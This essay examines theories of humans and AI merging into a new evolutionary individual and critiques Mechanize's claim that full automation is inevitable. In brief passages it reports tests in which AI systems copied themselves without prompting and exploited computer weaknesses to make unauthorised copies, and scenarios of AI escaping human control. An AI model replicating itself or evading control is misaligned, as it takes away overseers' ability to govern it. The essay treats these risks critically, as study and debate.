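### Three routes to a new individual

Biologists usually describe two kinds of transition, one in which relatives stay together, as an animal's cells do, and one in which unrelated partners join, as in the origin of the complex cell. A union of humans and AI fits neither well, because humans made the AI. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, therefore proposes a third possibility, in which a lineage produces a new component itself and later incorporates it into what parents pass on to offspring.

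Most things that lineages produce never create a new individual. Copied genes remain part of the same organism, and tools and language have changed human evolution without doing so. An organism's products usually remain part of it or its surroundings, but transmissible cancers are a rare exception. One such cancer began as cells in a dog and now spreads between dogs as a separate lineage, which shows that a new lineage can start inside an existing individual. However, the cancer still harms the dogs. Rainey also cites microbial experiments in which mutant cells that exploited a group came to act as the group's means of reproduction, which is closer to what a merger with AI would require.

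He considers three routes:

1. A long-lasting AI, centralised or spread across networks, influences human evolution without reproducing.
2. AI systems reproduce and evolve independently, then form partnerships with people.
3. Parents reliably pass AI on to their children, so each family and its AI descend together.

On the first route, AI can change which people have the most children, and it may make a later transition more likely. But the combination of humans and AI has no offspring, so no new individual has formed. Rainey allows a borderline case, in which institutions let people have children only together with particular AI systems. Even this case would mostly fall outside his definition unless the combination itself reproduced. The second and third routes could both lead to combinations that reproduce.

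### How close present systems are

Rainey places today's large language models on the first route. Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, so the models change cumulatively, but they do not reproduce together with their users.

Variation already exists, since people use different systems in different ways. Inheritance is the weakest point. Parents pass on devices and subscriptions, but if one company updates everyone's AI centrally, a child's AI resembles the neighbours' as much as the parents'. The third route would require families to pass on something of their own, such as an assistant that remembers decades of conversations and still behaves differently from other families' assistants because of them.

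There has been more progress towards AI systems that reproduce. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They do not regard this as a result of evolution, but think it could lead to uncontrolled evolution. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators still need a reproducible way to tell when a system can evolve enough to justify controls. Even a clearly evolving AI would complete only part of the second route, because its reproductive success would also have to become tied to people's.

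Businesses may offer a quicker way. Rainey notes that they vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt explains that copying a business is expensive because somebody has to train the staff and transfer the structure. If AI agents held most of a firm's knowledge and routines, its owners could start a second firm by copying the agents and hiring new people. A restaurant chain does something similar when it opens a branch, but the branch still belongs to the chain. For selection to act on each new firm, the firms would need to succeed or fail separately.

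Schönfeldt's analysis is theoretical and preliminary, but if it is right, selection among firms could work far faster than selection through human births. Rainey expects that such firms would train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines.

A combination of humans and AI could meet all of Rainey's conditions and still have no mind of its own. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats these as separate questions and describes five levels of integration between humans and AI. They range from a person using AI as a tool to the two jointly maintaining and revising memories that guide what they do. Shi judges that nobody has established a case of the highest level. Spencer's question of whether the whole can feel would therefore remain open even if biologists agreed that a new evolutionary individual existed.

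Scientists are still working out what would count as evidence. ProSocial World's *Evolving AI*, the programme for a meeting at Harvard in October 2026, starts from the premise that AI "can be seen as a major evolutionary transition", but it also raises the question of what evidence would show that a new kind of individuality is emerging. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a September working group, partly funded by Google, that plans to publish a position paper on merger as a model for relations between humans and AI. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) announced a workshop in Plön for November, but no results were public by early December. The announcement also makes clear that Rainey's 2026 paper does not predict a transition, a more cautious position than in 2023, when he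 called one "likely".

### Why a single worldwide AI does not fit the pattern

The worldwide AI that Rainey and Hochberg imagine fits Rainey's first route, because it does not reproduce. It could become more powerful and absorb every other AI without becoming a new individual in his sense. So anyone who expects a single global AI because cells once merged is relying on cases that differ from it in an important way.

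The full Price equation shows why the difference matters:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is a trait of each whole, such as how well its parts cooperate, and w is the number of successors it leaves. The first term measures selection among wholes. In the second term, E marks an average and Δz is the change in the trait between a whole and its successors. (Hendrycks's simpler version omits the second term because it assumes exact copying.) If there is only one whole, nothing varies, so the covariance is zero, the first term disappears, and any change must come from inside the whole.

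In the experiment with bacteria, the second term was the green cells' tendency to take over, and choosing the most evenly mixed communities worked against it. A single worldwide AI would have no such check. If some of its component programs took more computing power than they needed, they could spread at the expense of the rest, and no better-organised rival would exist to replace the whole system.

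The AI's designers might prevent this by monitoring its parts, or by testing many versions before letting one take over. They might even do this better than natural selection would. But we would have to judge that by their record as engineers, because cells and animals became cooperative without engineers and among many rivals.

Past transitions are weak evidence that a single worldwide AI will emerge. One could still arise through conquest, a treaty or the kind of technological lead that Bostrom discusses.

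### Could competition leave one winner?

Someone who expects unification can reply that competition might produce it and then end. A knockout tournament leaves one champion, who has still gone through selection. Firms run by AI might likewise take over their rivals until only one remained. That firm would have no competitors, but it would still have the features that helped it win.

This is a good reply, and it means that a lone AI could be a product of *earlier* selection. Complex cells are a partial precedent, since all those alive today descend from one ancestral population, and any competing lines that existed have died out. But that population left many descendants, including oak trees, mushrooms and people, so the precedent is for a single surviving lineage rather than a single surviving individual.

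The skills that let a competitor win may also have little to do with running the world well. Caplan's point about governments applies to firms too, since a firm with no rivals left is no longer under pressure to treat people decently. Organisms often lose features that selection no longer maintains. Many birds on islands without predators lost the ability to fly, and several kinds of cave fish lost their eyes. Unlike a bird, an AI might preserve its good features on purpose, but only if it wanted to.

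Economics and politics would mostly determine whether competition continued until one firm was left. Many markets support several large firms for decades, and governments sometimes block mergers. Reproduction would also make a single winner less likely, because every successful firm that copied itself would create more potential rivals. The firms that best fit Rainey's theory would therefore tend to produce many human–AI individuals.

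### Stability, and who benefits from it

In the Max Planck Institute's announcement of the 2025 article, Hochberg says a merger of humans and AI would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". He adds that the parts lost autonomy in many past transitions, but that the eventual results were "more complex and stable forms of organisation".

Biologists can study whether a form of organisation is complex or stable without deciding whether it is good. But Hochberg mentions these features to explain why a loss of autonomy need not threaten us, and that explanation works only if they are benefits. His value premise is something like "greater complexity and stability can make up for lost autonomy". They might if the people who lost their autonomy also lived better lives, but a dictatorship can be complex and stable too. It also doesn't help much that such a change would be normal in evolution,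 since extinction is normal as well.

Even the factual claim depends on what "stable" means. If it means that the parts seldom return to living alone, the claim is true of mitochondria, but it should not reassure anyone who might want to leave. If it means that the new wholes last a long time, the evidence is mixed. A mammal species typically survives for only a million years or so, and mass extinctions have wiped out most species of marine animals while bacteria survived. Biologists also know far more about transitions that lasted than about unions that soon fell apart, because those would have left few traces.

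Rainey's 2026 paper is less reassuring. He writes that parts have lost autonomy in every known transition, and that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not protect us, because selection on the combined individual does not depend on which part came first.

Rainey and Hochberg think people can still influence the outcome. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they consider it hard to predict whether a transition would be adaptive, and they want people to steer it towards cooperative integration and maintaining human agency. Maintaining human agency is openly a human value, and most people would share it. But the two goals conflict if Rainey is right that parts always lose autonomy, because people could then keep their full agency only by stopping before the transition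 was complete.

The article nevertheless ends by suggesting that people may do better to guide such a change than to fight it. This advice would make sense if resistance were hopeless or the change were good, but a speculative hypothesis cannot establish either. People could resist by blocking the conditions Rainey describes. A government could forbid any rule that tied having children to using a particular AI, guarantee everyone the right to delete an inherited assistant, and restrict the copying of firms run by AI.

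Szathmáry, one of the founders of the theory of major transitions, wants much stricter limits. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish bred from feral AI much as Boudry and Friederich do. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, reports that he and his co-authors advise that AI reproduction must remain under "absolute and complete" centralised human control. This would be very hard to achieve, since anyone with suitable computers can copy a model that its developer has published for download.

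Rainey and Hochberg disagree with Szathmáry less than their differing advice suggests. Szathmáry fears a transition in which AI replaces or dominates humans, and Rainey and Hochberg also warn that AI evolving by Darwinian principles could become uncontrollable, but they are more open than he is to a transition that includes humans. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that present trends in AI are not yet evidence of a major transition, but that a symbiosis of humans and machines would definitely be one if it took hold.

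### Mullins turns the hypothesis into a purpose

Mullins, in *The Next Evolutionary Individual*, goes further than Rainey and Hochberg by looking for a "telos", or purpose, in the joining of humans and AI. Mullins says the question is how they will integrate, not whether, and proposes that their shared purpose should be human "flourishing under constraint", or living well with limited time, energy and attention.

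That value premise is attractive, but it does not come from the biology. Mullins writes that the mitochondrion and its host "internalised each other's success criteria", which suggests a fair agreement. But in Rainey's description of the same merger, the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. If nature has a purpose in such mergers, the flourishing of both partners seems an unlikely one.

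The essay also promotes Onlife, Mullins's design for a personal AI that would learn from a user's calendar, movements and habits. Onlife might be useful whether or not humans and AI are becoming one individual. But readers should be a little wary, because the "proper telos of technology" resembles Mullins's own project.

Another recent article, *Instrumental succession*, argues for "actively pursuing" a merger but also claims that it has already happened, because developers built language models out of human thought. This is a much weaker sense of "merger" than Rainey's. A library also consists of human thought, but libraries and their readers do not reproduce together. If a merger in the weak sense has already happened, nobody needs to pursue it, and it gives us no reason to pursue a closer one.

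Mullins predicts many AI systems, each "bound to a human life", and does not want a single superintelligence. Such systems would leave people more independent than a worldwide AI would. Under Rainey's conditions, however, a system like this would form a new evolutionary individual with its user only if the user's children inherited it. Someone who only wanted help with living well could let their children start with a new system.

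## Mechanize: the claim that the future can only be hastened or delayed

Mechanize is a start-up that wants AI to take over all the work people now do for a living. Its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, think people can do little about automation except make it come sooner or later. Rainey and Hochberg, by contrast, think people could still guide a merger with AI. Mechanize's founders do not predict that AI systems will merge with one another or with humanity, but this report includes them because they state the argument from inevitability so plainly.

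Mechanize builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI, according to its launch announcement, quoted in *You Better Mechanize*. In the simulations, an AI has to use a computer, coordinate with others, cope with interruptions and finish long tasks with no clear measure of success. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), the founders explain why they expect full automation to arrive with or without them.

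### A stream running into a valley

The founders borrow the term "tech tree" from strategy games, where it means a chart of which inventions make which others possible. They claim the tech tree is "discovered, not forged".

Some of their evidence comes from inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. The founders infer that once the prerequisites for an invention exist, somebody soon makes it. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

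The founders also compare societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. The founders liken this to eyes, which evolved separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and squid, but have a lens, an iris and a retina in both groups. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which every society will eventually find.

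Mechanize compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley rather than to a ship's captain. It argues that banning some technologies and promoting others can put barriers in the stream's way, but "will only delay the inevitable".

The founders consider two apparent exceptions, nuclear power and human cloning. Governments have held back nuclear power, but the founders think this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, since these have no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Nobody has cloned a human being, but cloning has been feasible for only about one generation. The founders think AI resembles nuclear weapons, because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work and a country that refused it would fall far behind.

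Mechanize's founders reject the hope that companies will build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. They call this a "false choice" because, they argue, AI that replaces workers will eventually be more competitive. In their view, a company can only speed the change up or stand aside while others start it.

### What the conclusion takes for granted

To get from this forecast to a reason for founding Mechanize, the argument needs five steps:

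1. Humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anybody chooses.
2. AI that can fully replace human workers is one of these technologies.
3. So people can hasten full automation or delay it, but they cannot prevent it.
4. A fully automated world would be good, and it is better to reach it sooner than later. (This is the value premise.)
5. So people ought to hasten it.

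The founders spend most of the essay on the first three steps. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the essay, counts only "a paragraph and a half" on why the automated world would be good. That part promises great wealth, medical progress and experiences that would make today's best seem like "pale shadows".

The founders say even less about why sooner is better. They claim that the benefits of automating all jobs will probably far exceed the costs, and infer that people should accelerate automation. But that compares a world with automation to a world without it, which they have just argued is impossible. If automation is inevitable, the relevant comparison is between getting it early and getting it late. Later could be better, just as a patient who certainly needs an operation may do better to wait until the surgeon has had more practice.

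Barnett has offered a better argument elsewhere. He thinks faster progress in AI will bring medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives, so many people would die because of a delay. This is a serious objection to delay. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and if automated research would eventually prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths. But suppose AI might also kill all eight billion people alive today. If an extra year of preparation reduced the chance of that by 0.4 percentage points, it would save 32 million lives on average, slightly more than the delay would lose.

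Barnett doubts that a pause would meaningfully reduce the danger. He may be right, but that depends on what researchers and governments would do with the extra time. The history of aluminium and telephones doesn't help us decide whether he is.

The founders' decision to build is the part of their position they defend least. If others would automate the economy anyway, Mechanize changes only the date, but any argument that this frees the company from blame for the result also denies it credit. If Mechanize brings automation forward by a month, it can claim a month of earlier cures only if it also accepts responsibility for a month's less preparation. Nor does it remove blame that someone else would have done the same, since a chemist who sells nerve gas to a dictator is guilty even if a rival would have made the sale.

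### Whether the automated world would be good

The founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), make a fuller case in a companion essay, *Life after work*. They accept that full automation will make wages collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive, but expect people to live well anyway on investments, rent and government payments.

The founders cite the end of child labour as a precedent. Poor farming families needed their children's work, but machines made those families rich enough to do without it, and governments then outlawed most child labour and built schools. The founders expect much the same to happen to adults. They also note that governments in developed countries have raised social spending from less than a tenth of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% this century.

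Barnett and colleagues use Qatar to show how a small group can live off the work of a large one. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, while its citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. In the automated world, AI systems would take the place of the migrants, and all of humanity would take the place of the citizens. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if the American economy and its tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year.

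The argument depends heavily on the condition about tax revenue. The United States government now gets most of its revenue by taxing what people earn from their jobs. If wages collapsed, that revenue would collapse too, and Congress would have to tax the owners of AI instead. It might well do so, but this would be a political decision, and the owners would have a great deal of money to oppose it with. The founders reply that rich people have less political power than most of us think, since they have failed to abolish progressive taxes.

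The comparison with Qatar has a similar weakness. Qatar's citizens are secure partly because their state controls the army and the police and can send migrants home. If AI systems also did the policing and the fighting, most people would have no such control over the AI workforce or its owners. Other countries that depend on oil have treated their people much worse. Equatorial Guinea, for example, has earned a fortune from oil while most of its people have stayed poor.

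*Water Above the Ocean* uses the founders' determinism to question their optimism. It agrees with them that the way a society produces things largely determines what kind of society it is. For example, farming with ploughs rewards physical strength more than farming with hoes does, and societies that used ploughs became more patriarchal. By the same reasoning, governments probably treat citizens well partly because they need citizens' work. A government that no longer needed that work would have one less reason to treat them well. So the century of rising social spending may be poor evidence about an automated world, because governments depended on workers throughout that century.

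Barnett has been less confident than the company is in its essays. Earlier in 2025 he estimated a two-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within a hundred years. He added that people might then lose their other wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, in which case AI could be bad for human welfare. A good outcome therefore depends on laws and institutions that people would have to choose and defend. If people can do that, they can decide more about the future than when it arrives.

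### How much history leaves open

Luke Drago, whose company Workshop Labs builds AI meant to serve individual users, replied to Mechanize's founders in *Technocalvinism* (2025). He named their view after the Protestant reformer John Calvin, who taught that God decides before people are born which of them will be saved. Calvin still preached to convert people, and Drago thinks Mechanize is similarly inconsistent because it recruits engineers to bring about something it calls inevitable.

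This particular charge is unfair. A town that is certain to get electricity one day may still pay to get it ten years earlier, and the founders openly say they want to hasten automation.

Drago's historical argument is stronger. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never built carts, although the Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long. They had no horses or oxen to pull carts, but they could have pushed wheelbarrows. The Incas had llamas, but they loaded goods onto the animals' backs instead of hitching them to carts. So societies do not always adopt the solution that looks most efficient to us, even when they already have the idea.

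The founders could answer that carts did eventually reach Mexico. But the Spanish brought them, which shows that technologies spread, not that every society will invent the same ones. Drago also objects that the founders' claim cannot be proved wrong. If people hold a technology back, the founders can say that it gave no decisive advantage or that not enough time has passed, as they do with nuclear power and cloning.

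The choice of examples also matters. *No True Scotland* observes that people often count a society as a civilisation only if it had things like stone monuments and a standing army, which makes it circular to report that all civilisations converged on them. The Aztecs and the Spanish both ruled large states, so it is not very surprising that both had tax officials. Cahokia, a large settlement on the Mississippi, developed a complex hierarchy without writing.

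Still, ancient societies may be a poor guide to modern ones. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner, whom the same author quotes, thought technical change follows a more predictable path under capitalism, because firms that ignore a profitable method lose to firms that use it. This is probably the best defence of the founders' position. It relies on competition between modern companies, so the comparison between Cortés and the Aztecs adds little to it.

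Drago thinks people can steer technology even under capitalism by choosing what to develop first. He calls this "differential technological development", and his main example is renewable energy. Governments paid for wind and solar power when neither could compete with coal, and costs fell as production grew. The founders treat energy as an easy case because it has many substitutes, but some of those substitutes took decades of work to become affordable. Drago wants a similar effort for AI that helps people do their jobs, AI that runs on computers they control, and specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

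Solar power, which supplies the same electricity as a coal plant, succeeded because it became cheap. AI that assists a worker might never become as cheap as AI that needs no worker. Drago concedes that assistive AI may not stay competitive at every task. His 2025 argument also relied partly on AI agents being unreliable, and they have improved a great deal since. Still, the order in which inventions arrive can matter even if all of them will arrive eventually. If defences against computer attacks arrive a year after the attacks instead of a year before, hospitals may stop running and some patients may die.

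Another critic objected that history sometimes depends on one person. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system showed five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. If he had, nuclear war might have followed. The critic also pointed out that the Chinese had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed Europe far more because printers there needed only a few dozen letters, while Chinese printers needed thousands of characters.

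A colleague of this critic, who writes as senyakk, disagreed in *Human agency at stake*, arguing that the history of printing supports convergence over longer periods, since both traditions have ended up with digital type that handles every script. Senyakk considers automation inevitable but argues that its effects depend on who owns the machines. The same robots could let everybody work less, or could make a few owners richer while everybody else loses their income.

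The two colleagues may both be right. Petrov's decision may have affected whether civilisation survived, but it does not show that the survivors would have invented different things. Senyakk accepts the first three steps of the founders' argument but rejects their advice, which is evidence that the forecast alone does not support that advice.

*Water Above the Ocean* makes a similar point about Britain's colonies. Britain could not have governed them forever, so their independence was more or less inevitable. Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully. In India, the change displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Someone who said in 1940 that Indians could only hasten or delay independence would have left out most of what mattered to them.

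This author thinks delay can do harm. Self-driving cars could prevent many deaths, and the author expects campaigns against them to result in more people dying. But hurrying leaves society less time to prepare, which increases every risk of the change. The founders' own image of a stream fits this quite well, since a dam can protect a valley from flooding even though the river still reaches the sea.

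### Proposals to set the pace

The claim that automation will come whatever people choose assumes that companies and countries will keep competing and that voters will not stop them. In 2025, Fisher and Severini drew attention to the non-technical assumptions behind forecasts of this kind. In 2026, some of the people leading the competition proposed to change it.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for pacing AI development. The Associated Press reported that he had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could hold talks on safety. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing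 each limit, and the limits would rise over time.

These proposals show that leaders of two of the most advanced AI companies think the pace can be chosen, but not that they are right. An agreement would need a measure of ability that everybody trusts, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected within days that the one OpenAI suggested would be easy to game. Companies outside the agreement might also carry on and catch up. Mechanize's founders could say that they would expect these problems.

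Mechanize's founders claim that people can only hasten or delay automation, so they cannot dismiss a proposal to slow down as impossible. They have to argue that slowing down would be worse, and they barely defend that claim. Altman and Brockman went beyond delay when they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If never building it is a real option, the third step of the founders' argument is false.

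### Why inevitability appeals to people who build AI

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, calls the essay an example of what happens when "smart people do evil things" and find reasons to see themselves as heroes. He also objects that humanity may become better at acting together, and could then choose among technologies that it cannot choose among now.

Kulveit gives a calmer explanation in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Most people who work on advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and they are helping to make it more powerful. This is uncomfortable, since almost everybody wants to think of themselves as good. People also want to be on the winning side, and several centuries of experience have taught them that new technology usually makes life better. Kulveit thinks the belief that AI will arrive anyway is one of the ideas that spread by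 relieving this discomfort, and he quotes the founders' sentence about the only real choice as an example.

This is psychologically plausible, because someone who thinks the outcome is fixed can do well-paid and interesting work without feeling responsible for the consequences. Drago also suggests a commercial motive. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and a company trying to hire them benefits if they believe that refusing would change nothing.

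One reader replied that someone could write almost the same article about AI safety. A person who warns of catastrophe may also enjoy feeling heroic, and may have friends and a salary that depend on the danger being real. The reader thought it bad form to explain opponents' beliefs before answering their arguments. Kulveit admitted to somewhat similar worries about the spread of belief in AI doom. He had said from the start that he was not examining whether the ideas were true.

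The reply is correct. We cannot use an explanation that fits every side equally well to decide which side is right. A pharmaceutical company has an obvious motive to claim that its new drug works, and sometimes the drug does work. The motive is a reason to look at the trial more carefully, but we have to judge whether the drug works from the patients' results.

Barnett's history shows how little we can settle by studying motives. In 2023, before Mechanize existed, he described a future in which people gradually hand power to AI systems whose values then drift, until humans lose control or die out. He called it somewhat likely and very bad. Critics have quoted this as evidence that he changed his mind to suit his business. Barnett answers that his views have changed less than it seems, because he objects to AI taking power by force, not to people handing it over through law and trade. Either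 account might be true. But he also wrote in 2023 that people might use AI to foresee this outcome and work out how to avoid it, which was his main reason for thinking it less likely than not. If he was right, people can affect much more than the timing of automation.

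## What the cases share, and what a forecast can contribute to a decision

The table compares the eight cases. Its last column gives a judgment on whether the advice would still make sense if the forecast were wrong.

| Case | Forecast | Value premise | Stated? | Recommendation | Would the advice survive a false forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer | Societies grow larger and more interdependent, and war dies out | What matters is the happiness of whatever can feel | Yes | The state should serve its members | Yes. The members can feel and the state cannot, however societies develop |
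| Julian Huxley | Humanity pools its ideas, and rival philosophies merge | People should make as much progress as possible, as fast as possible | Yes | Work towards world political unity | In part. Preventing war would still be a reason |
| Stewart | Cooperative groups keep growing, and a planetary society comes next if people choose it | Life is better than oblivion | Yes | Build a unified global society | In part. Countries would still need to cooperate on war and climate change |
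| Bostrom and Hendrycks | Unchecked competition could remove what people value | Worthwhile lives and human wellbeing deserve protection | Yes | A singleton, if competition proves ruinous (Bostrom); safety research, regulation and treaties (Hendrycks) | In part. Some safety measures would still be cheap insurance |
| Sutton | AI or enhanced humans take over | People should embrace the next big step | No | Welcome succession, and avoid central control of AI | The welcome would not, but the warning about central control would |
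| Softmax | AI agents can learn to join into larger wholes, and later to join with people | Belonging to a flourishing whole is good for its parts | Only implied | Teach AI to share goals instead of controlling it | No, if agents cannot learn this. But joining need not be inevitable |
| Rainey and Hochberg | Humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual | Complexity and stability can make up for lost autonomy | No | Guide the change rather than fight it | No. There would be no change to guide |
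| Mechanize | AI will take over all work, whatever anybody chooses | Full automation is good, and sooner is better | Yes, with little argument | Hasten it | Yes. Builders would matter more if automation were not certain |

Mechanize relies on inevitability more openly than anyone else, but its case for building automation does not depend on it. *The future of AI is already written* argues separately that full automation is desirable. If it is desirable and might otherwise never happen, people have even more reason to help build it. The claim that automation is inevitable mainly serves to discourage anyone who wants to stop it.

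### Five kinds of value premise

Julian Huxley's standard of progress is a version of the view that later is better, at least along the right line of development. Spencer similarly called more evolved conduct better, though he appealed to happiness when he had to defend this claim. Few people would openly argue that whatever wins the evolutionary contest deserves to win, but Bostrom suspects that some people still hold the idea as a vague deference to the "natural order".

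Stewart's premise is that survival requires unification. Bostrom and Hendrycks argue that unchecked competition is worse than the alternatives. They only have to show that central control or regulation is better than letting ruthless competitors drive out everything worth having, not that it is attractive in itself. Julian Huxley similarly argued that only a world government could reliably prevent war.

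Softmax holds that parts flourish when they belong to a whole. Hochberg's remark about complex and stable forms of organisation is a less enthusiastic version of this view, in which the benefits of the whole make up for what its parts lose.

Sutton and Mechanize come closest to the view that people should welcome or hasten what they cannot stop. Mechanize's founders end their essay by saying that little can stop full automation and "We should be glad." Inevitability alone is no reason to be glad, so their argument depends on the other reasons they give, such as cures for diseases.

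Evidence can settle some of these disputes much better than others. Almost everybody wants life to survive and to contain some happiness, so the disagreements with Stewart, Bostrom and Hendrycks are mainly about facts, such as whether a divided world would destroy itself. Whether parts flourish in wholes is also partly a factual question, because researchers can find out how the members of a group are doing. But evidence cannot establish that later things are better, or that people should welcome whatever is inevitable, so anyone who relies on those premises has to defend them with ethical arguments.

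Spencer's own test fits none of these groups because it favours neither unity nor division. It is still useful for judging the other premises, because it directs attention to whoever can feel.

### Similar forecasts, opposite advice

Patel told Sutton that he agreed with all four steps of the argument for succession and with its conclusion, but the two still disagreed about what to do. Sutton encouraged people to think positively and work towards their own local goals, since they have much more control over their families than over the universe. Patel wanted people to give AI good values, much as parents try to raise honest children without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but he pointed out that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

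Stewart and Bostrom also rely on the same history of human societies growing larger, and both think this growth could end in a single order for the whole planet. Stewart wants people to dedicate their lives to building that order. Bostrom thinks such an order could be good or bad, and that if the costs and risks outweigh the benefits, "enlightened resistance" might make it less likely.

Bostrom and Sutton both observe that nobody is in charge of the world. Bostrom sees this as a problem that a singleton might solve. Sutton takes it as a reason to expect succession, and he advises against putting anybody in charge.

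People with opposite attitudes to evolution can also give similar advice. Stewart wants humanity to follow evolution's direction and Bostrom wants humanity to be ready to overrule it, but both see a case for a world order strong enough to restrain its members. A person's forecast of evolution is therefore a poor guide to what they will recommend.

### Ruling out the impossible

A forecast can still help with a decision, for instance by showing that an aim is impossible. Many philosophers accept the principle that "ought implies can". Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), who argue against the principle in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, define it as the claim that any agent who ought to do an act can do it. They list Kant, Sidgwick and Moore among its supporters. If the principle is right and nobody can prevent unification, then nobody has a duty to prevent it.

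*I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas, 2007) defends the principle that "ought" implies "can". It argues that obligations correspond to reasons for action, that reasons for action correspond to actions the person can take, and that a person can take an action only if they have both the ability and the opportunity. For example, a strong swimmer on another continent may have the ability to rescue a drowning child but not the opportunity.

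The main objections to the principle that "ought" implies "can" come from cases in which someone seems to still have a duty after losing the ability to carry it out. Vranas (2024), in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, describes an accountant who has to make sure that a company's tax return is filed by 5 p.m. At 4:55 the computer network crashes, and nobody can file it in time. If the principle is true, the duty would seem to end when the network crashes. This may be acceptable if the crash was bad luck, but suppose the accountant caused it to get out of the work. It would be strange if people could escape their duties by making them impossible. A defender of the principle can reply that the accountant did wrong earlier, by causing a crash that was easy to avoid.

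Similarly, a company could help start an AI race that nobody can stop, and then argue that it has no duty to stop it. Even if it had no such duty by then, the company would still be responsible for what it did while the race was avoidable.

*Counterexamples to ought implies can* describes another objection, King's example of parents who rightly tell a child to apologise to Grandma. It explains that an apology requires a suitable emotion, which people cannot produce just by willing it, so the child may have a duty to apologise now without being able to. Henne and colleagues instead used surveys to argue that ordinary speakers do not treat "can" as part of what "ought" means.

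In *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, Bradley tries to explain why people have conflicting intuitions about the principle that "ought" implies "can". He argues that the meaning of "ought" depends on context, so the principle can seem compelling even though it is false in many contexts. He concludes that philosophers cannot in general rely on it in their arguments.

These objections do little to weaken the case for using forecasts, because someone deciding what to do next has to choose among things they can do, whatever other obligations they may have. According to *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?* (2004), people in these disputes rarely reject the principle altogether. They usually argue that it holds only in a fairly weak form, which is enough here.

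A bigger problem for anyone who argues from inevitability is that the principle might excuse people from trying to prevent unification but cannot show that unification is good. Brennan and Southwood discuss the view that people have no duty to do what is infeasible, and they call it "patently false" that whatever is desirable must be feasible. A multipolar world might therefore be better than a unified one even if it is infeasible.

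It also matters why something is out of reach. In *Does "Ought" Imply "Feasible?"*, Southwood imagines Pecunia, a materialistic country where a modest tax to help the poor would fail because most middle-class people cannot bring themselves to work as hard for less money. A lone reformer has to plan around this reluctance, but it would be a bad excuse for the middle class to give for not helping the poor.

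Forecasts that nobody will stop AI are mostly of this kind. The forecasters expect governments and companies to keep developing it, though no law of physics forces them to. A single engineer can reasonably treat that as fixed, but the leaders of those governments and companies cannot, because the forecast is about their own choices.

### Finding means and choosing where to work

Forecasts also help people choose means to ends they already accept. Suppose a government wants people to keep control of AI, and expects systems that cut corners to spread. If those systems will spread because customers cannot tell which systems are safe, the government should pay for inspections. If they will spread because armies want them, inspecting consumer products will do little, and the government needs a treaty.

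Stewart's argument has this form, since he starts from a preference for life and looks to evolution to learn what survival requires. He also writes that his worldview "finds meaning solely in an understanding of the factual world", which doesn't fit his reply to Hume. He can learn from the facts, at most, how to get what he already values.

A forecast can also show people where their effort is most likely to matter. Patel's advice to give AI good values is most useful if AI is going to gain power. If that is very unlikely, people might do more good by working on something else.

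### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how forecasts and values combine. Suppose unification has a probability of 0.8, which falls to 0.6 if people resist, and resisting costs 1 unit of value. Call the value of the unified outcome U and the value of the multipolar outcome M. The expected values are then:

- Without resistance: 0.8U + 0.2M
- With resistance: 0.6U + 0.4M − 1

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 0.2(M − U) − 1, so resistance is worthwhile only if the multipolar outcome is worth over 5 units more than the unified one. If it is worth 10 units more, resistance gains 1 unit. If it is worth 3 units more, resistance loses 0.4 units, even though the multipolar outcome is better.

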